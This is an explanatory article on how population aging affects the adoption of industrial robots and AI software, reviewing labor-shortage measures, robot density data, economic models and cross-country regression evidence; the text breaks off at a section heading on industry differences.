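# How population aging affects the speed and location of AI and robot adoption

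## Aging, labor shortages and automation: the basic facts and measures

Population aging is a rise in the share of people who are older. Low birth rates and longer lives cause it, and over a few decades it reduces the number of working-age people. Employers short of workers can raise pay, hire people who were not working, recruit abroad, produce less, or automate, which means using machines or software for tasks that people used to do. How often they automate affects where robots and artificial intelligence (AI) spread first, and how quickly. The evidence linking aging to the use of industrial robots is fairly strong, but it is weaker for AI software, where the link may even run in the opposite direction. Much of the research concerns Japan, South Korea and Europe.

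### How fast the workforce shrinks

Among countries with more than 40 million people, Japan has the largest share of people aged 65 or over. In September 2026 it had 36.24 million people in that age group, 29.6% of its population, according to government estimates in Xinhua's *Proportion of people aged 65 or older in Japan hits record high* (2026). Official projections put the share at 34.8% in 2040. The next highest shares are 25.6% in Italy, 24.2% in Germany and 22.9% in France, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Odsetek osób w wieku 65 lat i więcej osiągnął rekordowy poziom* (2026). These three countries are also the most populous in the European Union (EU). Germany's share is now roughly what Japan's was in the early 2010s.

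South Korea's total population is projected to fall from 51.8 million to 36.2 million by 2072, according to South China Morning Post's *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch* (2026). That is a loss of 30%, or about 0.8% a year for 46 years.

The usual measure of population aging is the share of people aged 65 or over, but the main cross-country research on robots uses an *aging ratio*, which is the number of people aged 56 and over divided by the number aged 21 to 55. The ratio compares older adults with early- and mid-career adults and excludes children.

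The number of workers falls more slowly than the working-age population when a growing share of people work. *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan*, a simulation by Recruit Works Institute, the research arm of a large Japanese staffing company, illustrates this. The population aged 15 to 64 falls 20%, from 75.1 million in 2020 to 59.8 million in 2040. Labor supply, which includes people over 64, falls 12%, from 65.9 million in 2022 to 57.7 million in 2040. The different starting years explain only a little of the gap. The rest depends on who works. For example, the institute assumes that the share of married women aged 30 to 34 who are in the workforce rises from 71.5% in 2021 to 83.5% in 2040.

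About 9.43 million Japanese aged 65 or over had jobs in 2025, Xinhua reported, after 22 yearly rises in a row. They made up 13.8% of all workers, and about a quarter of their age group was working. Government policy encouraged this. Japan began raising the public pension age from 60 to 65 in 2001 and has required employers since 2006 to offer work to people aged 60 to 65, according to Asao, Seitani and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Aging and AI on Japan's Labor Market*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

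A headcount of older workers overstates how much labor they add, because Japanese seniors work fewer hours than seniors in comparable countries. Asao and colleagues attribute the shorter hours partly to pension rules and company retirement policies. An employee aged 65 or over whose wages and pension together exceed 510,000 yen a month loses some or all of the pension. In addition, 64% of companies still set the retirement age at 60, after which they can offer the same people non-regular work, meaning part-time, temporary or other flexible contracts.

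Once most of the women and older people who want jobs have them, the workforce has to shrink with the population. Recruit Works Institute expects Japan's workforce to start shrinking steeply around 2027. Demand for labor does not fall with it, since retired people still need deliveries, medical treatment and care. In the institute's simulation, demand rises slowly to 68.7 million workers by 2040, even without significant economic growth, leaving a shortage of 11 million.

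### Scarcity and shortage

In an ordinary market, wages would rise in response to that gap, some customers would go without, and some employers would buy machines, so 11 million posts need not stand empty. *Labor scarcity* is a fall in the supply of a type of worker relative to demand, and it tends to raise that type's wage. A *labor shortage* occurs when employers cannot fill posts at the wage they offer. Scarcity can exist without a shortage. If welders become rare and their pay rises by a third, every firm willing to pay the new wage gets its welders, and the other firms find a way to do without them.

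Labor shortages last when something stops pay from rising. In Japanese elder care, the government fixes the fees that nursing homes receive under public long-term care insurance, so a home that cannot find staff cannot raise its fees to fund higher wages, and jobs stay unfilled. A severe shortage therefore need not create a strong financial incentive to automate. When a factory is short of welders, wages rise, and the owner can weigh the higher wage bill against the price of a robot. In a nursing home short of staff, wages hardly rise, and the manager must buy any machine out of the same fixed income.

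Statisticians usually measure labor shortages in one of two ways. They survey employers and subtract the share with too many staff from the share with too few, or they divide the number of job openings by the number of applicants, so that a ratio above 1 means there are more openings than applicants. Neither measure includes data on pay.

These measures can give different results. Asao and colleagues show that in Japan in 2024, the survey measure reached a record, with around half of firms short of qualified full-time staff, while the ratio of new openings to applications was still slightly below its pre-pandemic peak. A survey of firms can count a company that lacks one accountant the same as one that lacks fifty drivers. Japan's official ratio covers only openings and applicants registered with public employment offices, so it misses hiring through private agencies and websites. Neither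 measure isolates the effect of aging. Construction, medical services, and information and communications technology (ICT) had the worst shortages in 2024, but in ICT the demand for scarce skills probably matters more than the age of the workforce.

### What counts as a robot, and as adoption

Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* defines an industrial robot as, roughly, a reprogrammable machine that moves in at least three directions and can do more than one job. A welding arm that a carmaker can refit for another task meets this definition, but a machine that only fills bottles doesn't, even if it saves a lot of labor.

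A service robot does useful work outside industrial production, such as cleaning floors or carrying supplies around a hospital. Whether a robot belongs in this category depends more on where it is used than on its hardware. The South China Morning Post describes unstaffed coffee shops in South Korea where a robot arm called Baris makes the drinks. A similar arm on an assembly line would be an industrial robot, but in a café it is not counted in factory statistics. South Korea had an estimated 9,000 unstaffed shops by the end of 2024, many of which use no robots and rely on self-service and customers' honesty. Owners of unstaffed shops mention both rising wages and trouble finding suitable staff, so scarcity and shortage can be hard to tell apart in practice.

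The main published figure for professional service robots is the number sold, which rose 24% in the latest yearly count, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent*. The federation is the industry's trade association and the source of nearly all robot statistics.

AI software includes programs that classify images or predict demand, and generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request. It is harder to count than robots because a firm can start using it with a monthly subscription, and an employee can use a chatbot without telling the firm. Researchers therefore rely on surveys or on *AI exposure*, the degree to which the abilities an occupation needs overlap with what AI can do. Exposure measures only the potential for use, so a highly exposed office may use no AI. *Physical AI*,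 meaning AI systems that control robots or other machines, is also blurring the boundary between AI software and robots.

Even for industrial robots, "adoption" can mean installations, the number of robots that factories put in during a year, or the stock, the total number in operation. Because robots last for years, the stock can grow while installations fall, as happened in the EU in 2025. Installations there dropped 11% (Popa, *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*, 2026), but the stock passed 700,000 for the first time (International Federation of Robotics, *European Union's Industrial Robot Stock Hits Record 700,000 Units*, 2026).

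*Robot density* is usually the stock of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, though some studies use 1,000 industrial workers. The 2024 densities in the table come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. The 2025 densities, which the federation published in November 2026, come from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*. The changes in installations, except the EU figure, come from the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

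| | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 | The same, 2025 | Change in yearly installations, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 | −1% |
| Germany | 449 | 469 | −8% |
| Japan | 446 | 452 | −19% |
| United States | 307 | 323 | +12% |
| EU | 231 | 240 | −11% |
| China | 166 | 193 | +20% |
| World | 132 | 152 | +11% |

Aging can raise robot density even when no one buys a robot, because it can reduce the number of employees by which the number of robots is divided. A country with 100,000 robots and 2 million factory employees has a density of 500 robots per 10,000 employees. If a tenth of those employees retire and nobody replaces them, the density rises to 556. Robot installations or imports are therefore better evidence of employers responding to aging.

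The employee counts used to calculate robot density also change between editions. In the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), China ranked third in the world and the global average for 2023 was 162. In the next year's edition, which used updated Chinese employment data, China ranked 22nd and the average was 132. The 2025 average of 152 is therefore a "record" only on the revised figures. South Korea's drop from 1,220 to 1,066 is probably also due to a revision, since its factories installed about 30,000 robots in 2025, close to their usual number. Comparisons within one edition are safer. In the 2026 edition, density rose about 35% in the EU and about 24% in North America between 2020 and 2025.

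A country can have many robots without getting much out of them. South Korea has the highest robot density in the world, but its manufacturers use only 34% of their factory data, which is below the world average, according to 이's *로봇 밀도 세계 1위 한국…공장 데이터 활용은 평균 밑돌아* (2026).

### Separating cause from coincidence

Countries' ranking by robot density does not match their ranking by age. Japan is the oldest large country but has less than half of South Korea's density. Italy is the second oldest and is not in the top ten. Industry explains part of the mismatch, because South Korea has many electronics and car plants, which are its biggest robot buyers. Yearly changes in installations do not track aging well either. The International Federation of Robotics lists demographic change among the lasting drivers of robot demand in the same release that reports Japan's 19% fall in installations. Both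 can be true because the share of older people in a population changes by only a fraction of a percentage point a year, while factory investment rises and falls with the business cycle.

Researchers deal with this by using regressions. A regression estimates how much one quantity tends to differ when another differs, among cases that are alike in other measured ways. The IMF paper has a convenient example, which asks whether sectors with older workforces later have worse shortages. Slightly simplified, the equation is:

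*shortage in sector i in year t = a(i) + b(t) + k × age share in sector i five years earlier + controls + error*

The term *a(i)* is a constant for each sector, which accounts for some sectors always being short of staff. The term *b(t)* is a constant for each year, which accounts for events that affect every sector, such as a pandemic. The controls include the previous year's shortage and the growth of wages and output. The term *k* measures the remaining link between age and shortage. Asao and colleagues found that aging sectors report more shortages five years later.

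The five-year delay helps because a shortage today cannot change who worked in the sector five years ago. But Asao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias may remain. For instance, a sector that is slowly losing its appeal to young people would end up with both an older workforce and unfilled jobs. With robots, the risk is that adoption causes aging instead of resulting from it. If the factories in a town automate and stop hiring, young people leave and the town's population becomes older.

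One way around this problem is to use an *instrumental variable*, an outside factor that affects the outcome only by shifting the supposed cause. For aging, birth rates from decades ago are a natural choice. Few births in the 1960s meant few forty-year-olds in the 2000s, and parents in the 1960s were not responding to robots adopted forty years later. The researcher uses the old birth rates to predict how much each country should have aged, then checks whether countries with more predicted aging adopted more robots. Young people who moved because of the robots don't affect the prediction, so they no longer distort the result.

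The weak point is the assumption that past birth rates affect robot adoption only through aging. Countries where births fell early may also have been richer or better educated, and either could increase robot adoption. Researchers can control for the alternative explanations they think of, but no statistical test rules out all the others, so how far to trust such a result is partly a matter of judgment.

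Researchers need to use these measures to answer three questions. The first is whether aging itself speeds up adoption, or whether older countries adopt more only because they tend to be rich and have car plants. The second is which technologies aging affects, since a welding robot, a lifting device in a nursing home and a chatbot replace very different work. The third is whether aging makes workers, patients and voters more willing to accept these machines.

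## Economic theory: when scarce workers lead to machines

A firm that cannot replace its retiring workers may get smaller. It has a reason to buy a machine only if the machine can do the work that has become expensive, so adoption depends on which workers become scarce as well as how many. Economists use the term *directed technological change* for the idea that prices and scarcity influence which technologies people invent and adopt. The main application to aging is *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021). In its model, aging leads firms to adopt robots because it makes manual production workers scarce.

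### The task model

Each industry in the model combines production tasks, such as welding and assembly, with service and support tasks, such as bookkeeping and sales. Machines can do some of the production tasks but none of the support tasks. Workers aged 21 to 55, whom the model calls "middle-aged", do all the production work, and workers aged 56 and over do all the support work. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that people lose their ability at manual work gradually. The sharp split is a simple way to represent the fact that physically demanding jobs tend to go to younger people.

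For each production task that a machine can do, the firm compares two costs. *W* is the wage of a middle-aged worker, and *A* is the worker's productivity relative to a machine, so *W/A* is what the firm pays people to do one machine's worth of work. *P* is the rental price of the machine. The firm automates when *W/A* is greater than *P*, and its proportional saving is:

*π = [1 − (A·P/W)^(1−ζ)] / (1−ζ)*

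The remaining symbol, *ζ* (zeta), is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily a firm can make up for less of one task with more of another. It is low in a car factory because extra painting does not make up for missing welds.

Suppose *A·P* is 1 and *ζ* is 0.5. At a wage of 0.9, the saving is about −11%. A machine would cost more than the worker, so the firm keeps the worker. The saving is about 9% at a wage of 1.1 and about 25% at 1.3, so an 18% wage rise more than doubles it. The exact value of *ζ* matters little here. At a wage of 1.3, the saving would be 23% with *ζ* near 0 and 26% with *ζ* near 1. Strictly, the saving *π* is the rate at which production costs fall as a firm starts to automate, so a *π* of 9% means that automating the first 1% of tasks cuts the cost of production work by about 0.09%.

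Industries differ in *A*. People are still much better than machines at handling limp fabric, for example, so a clothing maker might have an *A* of 1.2 and a metal shop an *A* of 1. If machines rent for 1 in both industries, only the metal shop automates at a wage of 1.1. At a wage of 1.3, the clothing maker also automates and saves about 8%. As wages rise, automation spreads from the industries where machines perform best to those where they perform less well.

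In the model, aging affects automation through wages. When the share of older workers rises, production workers become scarcer relative to support workers, so the wage of production workers rises and the wage of older workers, *V*, falls. Only the proportions matter, so if every age group shrank by a fifth, demand would shrink with them, wages would not change, and firms would have no new reason to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo also hold the rental price of machines fixed, however many machines firms want.

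### How inventors respond

Firms can rent only machines that someone has developed. In the model, one supplier per industry decides what share of production tasks to make automatable, and research costs rise steeply with that share. The supplier's profit is proportional to the industry's sales. Automating more tasks lowers the price of the industry's goods, and customers buy enough more that total sales rise. Each newly automated task saves more when wages are higher, so a wage increase makes previously unprofitable research profitable.

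The new machines take over some tasks, which lowers the production wage, but they also make goods cheaper, which raises demand for all workers. The first effect outweighs the second when the cost saving is small. Aging still leaves the production wage higher than it would otherwise have been, because if the new machines pushed it all the way back down, nobody would have had a reason to develop them.

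Workers in countries that import the robots do not have this protection. Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the model to a world in which some countries age faster, develop robots first and sell them abroad. Younger countries then get better robots without a shortage of workers, and their wages and employment can fall. Aging in Germany or Japan can therefore bring robots to countries with many young people, which makes it harder to predict a country's robot adoption from its own demographics.

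The model also predicts that aging encourages robot adoption most in industries that employ many middle-aged workers and in those where engineers can automate tasks easily. The overall effect on output per worker could be positive or negative. Earnings usually peak when people are in their forties, which suggests that an aging workforce loses some of its most productive members, but the machines that aging encourages raise productivity. Relative to other industries, those with good opportunities for automation should gain productivity, and their *labor share*, the fraction of income that goes to workers, should fall. The cross-country data mostly support these predictions.

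### Age structure or population growth

Abeliansky and Prettner (2021), in *Population Growth and Automation Density*, also conclude that demographic change encourages robots, but in their model the cause is slow population growth. Everyone of working age does the same kind of work, and total output is:

*Y = K^α · (L + M)^(1−α)*

*K* is ordinary machinery, *L* is the number of workers, *M* is the stock of robots and similar equipment, and *α* measures the importance of ordinary machinery. Workers and robots simply add up, so a robot is a perfect substitute for a worker and earns the same wage. Households save a constant fraction *s* of their income, and investors divide the savings between ordinary machinery and robots until both pay the same return. In a country with a fast-growing workforce, wages are low and a robot earns little. In a country with a shrinking workforce, wages are high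 and more of the savings go into robots. The number of robots per person in the next period, *m′*, depends on the current number, *m*, and on population growth, *n*:

*m′ = s(1−α)(α/(1−α))^α · (1+m)/(1+n) − α*

Suppose *α* is one third and the term divided by *1+n* in the equation equals 1. With a constant population, there are 0.67 robots per person. If the population shrinks by a tenth over one period, or about 20 years, there are 0.78, which is 17% more. Sharing the same robots among fewer people would raise the figure by only 11%, so the rest of the increase comes from investment shifting toward robots. The result also holds when households choose how much to save.

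A proportional decline in all age groups leads to more robots in Abeliansky and Prettner's model but not in Acemoglu and Restrepo's. The reverse is true when a large generation passes 55 while the population keeps growing. Real countries seldom experience one change without the other, because low birth rates both slow population growth and raise the share of older people. Each pair of economists finds support for its own model in robot data, although Acemoglu and Restrepo report that slower population growth does not explain their result.

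Rude (2024), in *Demographic Change, Automation and the Role of Education*, adds skills to the population-growth model. Automation equipment replaces unskilled workers but makes skilled workers more productive, as a robot does for the engineer who programs it. In the short run, total capital is fixed, and firms choose how much of it to put into automation. With typical values (*α* of one third, and equal weights on skilled and unskilled work), losing 100 unskilled workers moves 50 units of capital into automation. If 60 of the 100 are skilled, only 20 units move, and if the whole workforce is skilled, population decline doesn't change how capital is divided. Rude goes further and argues that a shortage of only skilled workers reduces the need for automation, because fewer people are left to use the machines well.

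More robots do not necessarily mean faster technological progress overall. In *From Secular Stagnation to Robocalypse?* (Basso and Jimeno, 2020), companies can spend research money on inventing new products or on automating existing ones. New products need human workers at first, so a slower-growing workforce makes them less attractive to invent, and research shifts toward automation. Robots then do a larger share of production, but growth in gross domestic product (GDP) per person falls because there are eventually too few new products to automate. Irmen's *Automation, Growth, and Factor Shares in the Era of Population Aging* also finds that falling fertility increases automation, but concludes that growth in GDP per person speeds up in the long run.

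### Does the argument extend to office AI?

Acemoglu and Restrepo built their model for factory robots. They noted in 2021 that AI could automate a broader set of tasks, but that little research existed on automating nonproduction work. Applying the model to AI in offices is therefore an inference, not one of their results.

Suppose instead that AI does support tasks, which older workers do in the model. Aging lowers the wage for these tasks, *V*. If *V* falls from 1.1 to 0.95 and AI costs 1 for the same work, using AI goes from saving 9% to costing 5% more than the worker. On this reasoning, aging need not encourage the adoption of office AI and may discourage it. This inference depends on several premises, some firmer than others.

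American census data support the premise that middle-aged workers are more likely than older ones to do production work. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the ratio of factory workers to office and service workers drops sharply from about age 50 or 55, and they find similar patterns in other countries. But the data end in 2008, and most office workers are under 56, so aging can shrink the office workforce too. For example, a country might have 100 middle-aged workers, 60 of them in offices, and 30 older workers, 25 of them in offices, with everyone else in production. If the middle-aged group shrinks by 20% and the older group grows by 20%, production loses 16% of its workers and offices lose 8%.

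In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, office pay would still fall in this example, because demand shrinks along with the workforce. But retired people keep consuming, so demand may shrink less than the model assumes, and office workers may become scarce too. Retirement also weakens the premise that older workers are plentiful. The aging ratio includes people aged 85, and even in Japan most people over 65 have no job, so the supply of older office workers grows much more slowly than the older population.

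In the model, automating production with factory robots always raises the wage of older workers, because cheaper production increases demand for the support work that goes with it. This works against the direct effect of aging on *V*, so *V* could rise or fall overall.

The inference also assumes that AI replaces office workers, but much of it helps them instead. For tools that make workers more productive, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that aging has an ambiguous effect even in production work. Scarcity makes it more worthwhile to equip each worker well, but automation leaves workers fewer tasks in which to use the equipment. AI may also substitute for experience. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, cites field evidence that generative AI raises productivity most among less experienced workers. If AI does replace some experience, a workforce with many experienced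 people needs it less, which would strengthen the inference.

The price of AI may matter more than any of this. When AI costs 1, a fall in the wage *V* from 1.1 to 0.95 is enough to stop firms from buying it. When AI costs 0.1, the formula gives a saving above 130% at either wage, and every firm adopts. The saving can exceed 100% because it measures the rate at which costs start to fall. Demography affects the decision when machines and people cost about the same. This is often true of a robot and a welder, but less often of a chatbot subscription and an accountant, at least for tasks the chatbot does well.

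Together, these points make a weaker link between aging and office AI more likely than a clearly negative one. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that aging has no positive effect on the adoption of computers. In Abeliansky and Prettner's theory, by contrast, labor in general becomes scarce, so a shrinking population should encourage any technology that replaces people, in offices as well as factories. Physical AI does production work, so both theories imply that aging encourages its adoption.

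### Forces that work against automation

An older objection is that a shrinking population means a smaller market. Developing a machine has a large fixed cost, and a firm that expects fewer customers has less reason to pay it. Much of the earlier research on directed technological change found that larger markets attract more innovation. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, develop more drugs for age groups that are growing. Acemoglu and Restrepo largely remove this problem by assuming that research costs are proportional to an industry's sales, so a market half the size needs half the research budget.

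A better reply is that a robot maker that exports doesn't depend on the number of customers at home. In 2017 factories worldwide installed about 381,000 robots, and according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, more than 80% of them were exports from Germany and Japan to over 50 countries. A factory that exports its products is in a similar position. But this reply fails for businesses that must serve local people. A supermarket in a town that is losing residents may be short of cashiers and still have too few customers to justify automatic checkouts.

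Aging may also reduce the supply of inventors. Basso and Jimeno assume that a fixed share of new workers go into research and that some leave it as they age, reflecting evidence that researchers are most inventive in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers. Fewer young workers then means fewer researchers. Automation still rises in their model because research shifts toward it. An aging country can also buy machines invented elsewhere.

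The age of owners and managers also matters, because they may retire before a robot pays for itself. An industrial robot lasts about 12 years on average. Suppose one costs 120,000 euros and saves 15,000 euros a year, so it pays for itself in eight years. An owner of 45 would buy it, but an owner of 66 who plans to close the business in five years would recover only 75,000 euros plus the resale value. In principle, an older owner who can find a buyer for the firm could still buy the robot and sell the firm for more, since the buyer would get the remaining savings. A small workshop with no successor is more likely to let its equipment wear out and close. Its customers may then go to a larger firm that does automate. In that case, aging affects which firms, and perhaps which towns, have robots more than it affects the total number of robots.

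Training has a similar time limit. If learning a new system costs 3,000 euros in lost work and raises an employee's output by 1,200 euros a year, the employer needs two and a half years to recover the cost. A 40-year-old will probably stay that long, but someone who retires in two years will not. Employers can train younger colleagues instead, and later retirement gives employers more time to recover the cost. Training is also less of a problem for factory robots, because specialist companies called integrators install, program and maintain them, and most production workers never have to learn how. Office AI usually requires each user to change how they work. An older staff is therefore more of an obstacle to adopting office AI than robots, unless the software needs little training.

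All the models above depend on wages rising when workers become scarce, which fixed fees can prevent in Japanese nursing homes. In the worked example, the wage then stays at 0.9, and the formula still gives a saving of −11% even though jobs are empty. But an employer who cannot hire anyone at 0.9 is choosing between a machine and an unfilled post, which costs the employer the income it loses. If an empty post forces a nursing home to turn residents away and lose 1.3 in fees, a machine at 1 is worth buying.

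This reply holds only if the machine does enough of the missing worker's job for the home to accept the resident, which is a much higher standard than saving some staff time. If regulations require a minimum number of human staff per resident, even a very capable machine won't let the home recover the lost fees. The home also needs the money for the machine up front. Adoption therefore depends heavily on subsidies and regulation.

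### Saving, interest rates and the cost of machines

Aging can also make machines cheaper, a possibility that Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude by fixing the rental price. People who expect to live longer save more for retirement, which pushes interest rates down and makes machines cheaper to finance. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which it loses value. A robot that costs 100,000 euros and loses 8% of its value a year costs 12,000 euros a year at an interest rate of 4%, and 11,000 at 3%. If the robot and a worker cost the same at 4%, the robot is about 8% cheaper than the worker at 3%, even if wages haven't changed.

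A fall in interest rates reduces the yearly cost of equipment by a smaller percentage if the equipment goes out of date faster. If an AI server loses 30% of its value each year, the same fall in interest rates reduces its yearly cost by only 3%. A firm that pays for AI by monthly subscription borrows nothing and benefits only if the provider passes on its own lower costs. Low interest rates should therefore encourage investment in long-lived robots more than in AI, which is another reason to expect aging to be linked more strongly to robots than to AI.

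Yango models AI as a separate type of capital and compares the effects of longer lives and better AI. When people live longer, households save more, so the interest rate falls by about 0.2%, the return on AI capital falls by about 0.11%, and the stock of AI capital grows. When AI improves, investors want more AI capital, so its return rises by 0.43% and the interest rate rises by 0.08%. Aging therefore makes capital for AI cheaper, but rapid progress in AI makes capital more expensive for everyone, including manufacturers that want to buy robots.

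These effects are small, and comparing them is artificial because Yango gives the two changes the same typical size to study how they work. In reality, AI has been changing much faster than life expectancy. Yango cites an estimate that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. If investment on that scale raises interest rates by more than aging lowers them, the savings channel will do little to speed up automation for now. The increase in longevity in the model also fades over time, but populations stay old for decades.

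The two effects on returns go in opposite directions no matter how easily AI can replace workers, but AI's effect on wages depends on how easily it can. In Yango's main case, better AI raises wages because the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is 2, below the threshold of about 3 above which better AI would lower them. There is little direct evidence on the true elasticity. If it is above the threshold, better AI would lower wages and weaken one of the reasons to automate.

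Other models with saving also connect longer lives to automation. In *Aging and Automation in Economies with Search Frictions* (Zhang, Palivos and Liu, 2021), where workers and employers take time to find each other, a rise in life expectancy leads firms to replace low-skilled workers with machines and high-skilled workers. In Basso and Jimeno's model, longer lives increase automation even when population size stays constant. But demographic change has no effect on automation in their model if the retirement age rises enough to keep the ratio of working life to retirement constant, because people then work longer and have less need for extra savings. A country that raises its retirement age quickly should therefore automate less in response to aging than one that doesn't.

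Saving can also fall as a population ages. Workers in their fifties save a lot, but retired people spend their savings, and Abeliansky and Prettner note that some economists expect investment to decline for this reason. The cost of capital might then fall as a large generation nears retirement and rise again once most of them have retired.

Yango models a single country that neither lends nor borrows abroad, so its extra savings must finance its own machines. In practice, savers can invest in other countries. A Japanese pension fund can buy shares in an American data center as easily as in a factory in Nagoya, and a Polish manufacturer can borrow German savings. The savings of older countries can therefore lower the cost of machines around the world, which affects how fast automation spreads but gives those countries little advantage in adopting it first. The scarcity of production workers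 is much more local, because welders do not move between countries as easily as money does.

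## Comparisons across countries: aging and industrial robots

Countries that aged faster after 1990 also added far more robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo split 60 countries into a faster-aging half and a slower-aging half. Between 1993 and 2014, the average number of robots per 1,000 industrial workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the faster-aging half and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the slower-aging half. They spend most of the study testing whether aging caused the difference.

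Acemoglu and Restrepo take their robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics. Of the 60 countries in their sample, 31 belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Their main estimate leaves out Japan, the country people cite most often as an example of aging and automation. Until 2000 the federation counted some single-purpose machines there as robots, so the Japanese figures from before and after that year aren't comparable. The researchers dropped Russia for a similar reason, along with five oil-rich states whose age structure depends heavily on immigration.

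### The main estimate

The core of the study is one regression:

*yearly increase in robots per 1,000 workers = β × aging + controls + error*

Here "aging" is the change in the aging ratio from 1990 to 2025, with United Nations forecasts for the later years. The number of workers is held at its 1990 level, so a shrinking workforce can't raise the result by itself. The controls are region, income per person, population, average schooling and the aging ratio in 1990.

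The estimate of β is 0.73, with a standard error of 0.22. Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret this to mean that a 10-point rise in the aging ratio goes with 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers over the period, compared with an average increase of about 3. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.6 to 2.4 robots, so chance alone is unlikely to produce such a link, but its size is quite uncertain.

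Acemoglu and Restrepo use Germany and the United States as an example. Between 1990 and 2025 the aging ratio rises by 51 points in Germany and 28 in the United States. They round the difference to 20 points and calculate that German demographics would have given the United States three more robots per 1,000 workers, halving the gap in adoption. This gap is presumably the difference in how many robots the two countries added after 1993, since the regression explains that difference. In 2014 Germany had 17.1 robots per 1,000 industrial workers and the United States had 8.4, so three more would have closed only about a third of the gap in the total stock.

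The estimate for Germany also depends on the method. When Acemoglu and Restrepo weight countries by manufacturing output, β rises to about 1.2 and aging explains 80% of the gap. MIT News' *Study*, the university's own summary, uses the 80% figure. Their 2018 working paper put the share at 25%, with only 0.9 more robots for each 10 points of aging, and their 2019 slides, which used 52 countries, put it at 40%. The link between aging and robots holds in every version.

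The published study's introduction says aging explains "close to a half" of the variation between countries in robots and other automation technologies, while its results section gives 35% for robots. The 35% comes from a regression of robot adoption on aging alone. Acemoglu and Restrepo don't say which calculation the larger figure refers to, but two of their results come close to it. Adding world regions to the regression raises the share to 48%, but that is the share explained by aging and region together. Aging alone explains about 50% of the variation in robot exports, which reflect where robots are made rather than where they are used. The right figure for adoption is 35%, but it isn't the share that aging *caused*, because older countries also tend to be richer and more industrial.

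The table compares their results for robots in use with those for trade and patents. Robot imports and exports are relative to a country's trade in all intermediate goods (goods that firms use in production). Robotics patents are relative to all its American patents.

| | Countries | Effect of 20 points more aging | Share of Germany–US gap | Variation explained by aging alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
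| Robots in use per 1,000 workers | 60 | 3 more over the period | 50% | 35% |
| Robot imports | 129 | 64% higher | about 50% | just over 20% |
| Robot exports | 103 | about double | all | about 50% |
| Robotics patents | 69 | 24% higher | about 50% | 35% |

### Birth rates as the instrument

Robots could have changed a country's age structure through migration, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's aging from its birth rates in seven five-year periods, from 1950–54 to 1980–84. With predicted aging, β is 0.78, almost the same as before, so migration in response to robots doesn't explain the result.

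Birth rates predict aging less reliably within the OECD sample. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the estimation with a single instrument, the percentage fall in the birth rate between 1960 and 1980, and obtained somewhat larger estimates of 0.87 for all countries and 1.28 for the OECD.

The instrument doesn't account for lasting national differences, such as strong engineering schools. Rude criticizes the study on this point because the main regression has no separate constant for each country. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly address this by dividing the years into 1993–2005 and 2005–2014, giving each country its own trend, and testing whether it added robots faster in the period when it aged faster. The estimate was 0.92, with a standard error of 0.48. When they weighted countries by manufacturing output, it fell to 0.53 with a standard error of 0.33, which isn't distinguishable from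 zero at the usual thresholds. With only two periods per country, this test can't be very precise. So the evidence for a link between aging and robots is much weaker within countries than across them.

Rude also objects that the samples of 60 and 31 countries are small and lead to statistically insignificant results. The samples are small, but the main estimate is more than three standard errors from zero.

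### Other machines, and the null result for computers

Acemoglu and Restrepo also used customs records, which don't depend on the federation's robot counts. They again used birth rates as the instrument and found that faster-aging countries import relatively more numerically controlled machines, automatic welding machines, automatic machine tools, and weaving and knitting machines. Automatic conveyors were the only exception among the automation technologies. The results for exports were much the same.

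The evidence for robot imports and patents is weaker than the table suggests. Past birth rates predict aging less well in those samples, and neither result in the main version is distinguishable from zero on a test designed for weak instruments (*p* = 0.22 for imports and 0.13 for patents). The results for robots in use and robot exports are distinguishable from zero on the same test.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found no link between aging and imports of manual machine tools or manual welding machines. If aging countries merely had more metalworking, they should have imported more of these too. The researchers also found no link for vending machines or laundry machines, which counts against the idea that older customers create the demand for automation.

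Imports and exports of computers also showed no link to aging, and the relationship between aging and computer patents was zero or negative. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that computers often help people do their existing tasks and automate a smaller set of tasks, so their theory does not predict that aging countries will buy more of them.

This is the closest the cross-country data come to office technology, and it fits the argument that aging makes production workers scarce, not workers in general. It is indirect evidence about AI, because the trade figures end in 2015, before generative AI, and measure only hardware that crosses borders. They don't include a company that puts new software on its existing computers. A null result also doesn't prove that the effect is exactly zero.

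### American local areas

Comparisons within one country remove many differences in law and national policy. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 722 American commuting zones, groups of counties that approximate local labor markets. They had no robot counts for such small areas, so they recorded whether each zone had at least one robot integrator. About 20% of zones did. They used integrators as a proxy because integrators tend to locate near their customers.

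With birth rates as the instrument and a full set of controls, 10 points more aging raised an area's chance of having an integrator by 6.45 percentage points. Without the instrument, the increase was only about 1.5 points and barely significant. Acemoglu and Restrepo expected some difference because people move between local areas more readily than between countries. A town with thriving, automated factories may attract young workers, which hides the link between aging and automation. But the instrument more than quadruples the estimate, so the result depends heavily on whether the instrument is valid, and the American evidence supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

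In zones that aged faster, the wages of manufacturing workers rose relative to other wages, particularly for blue-collar workers. This also supports the proposed mechanism, because their wages should rise if aging makes them scarce.

### Differences between industries

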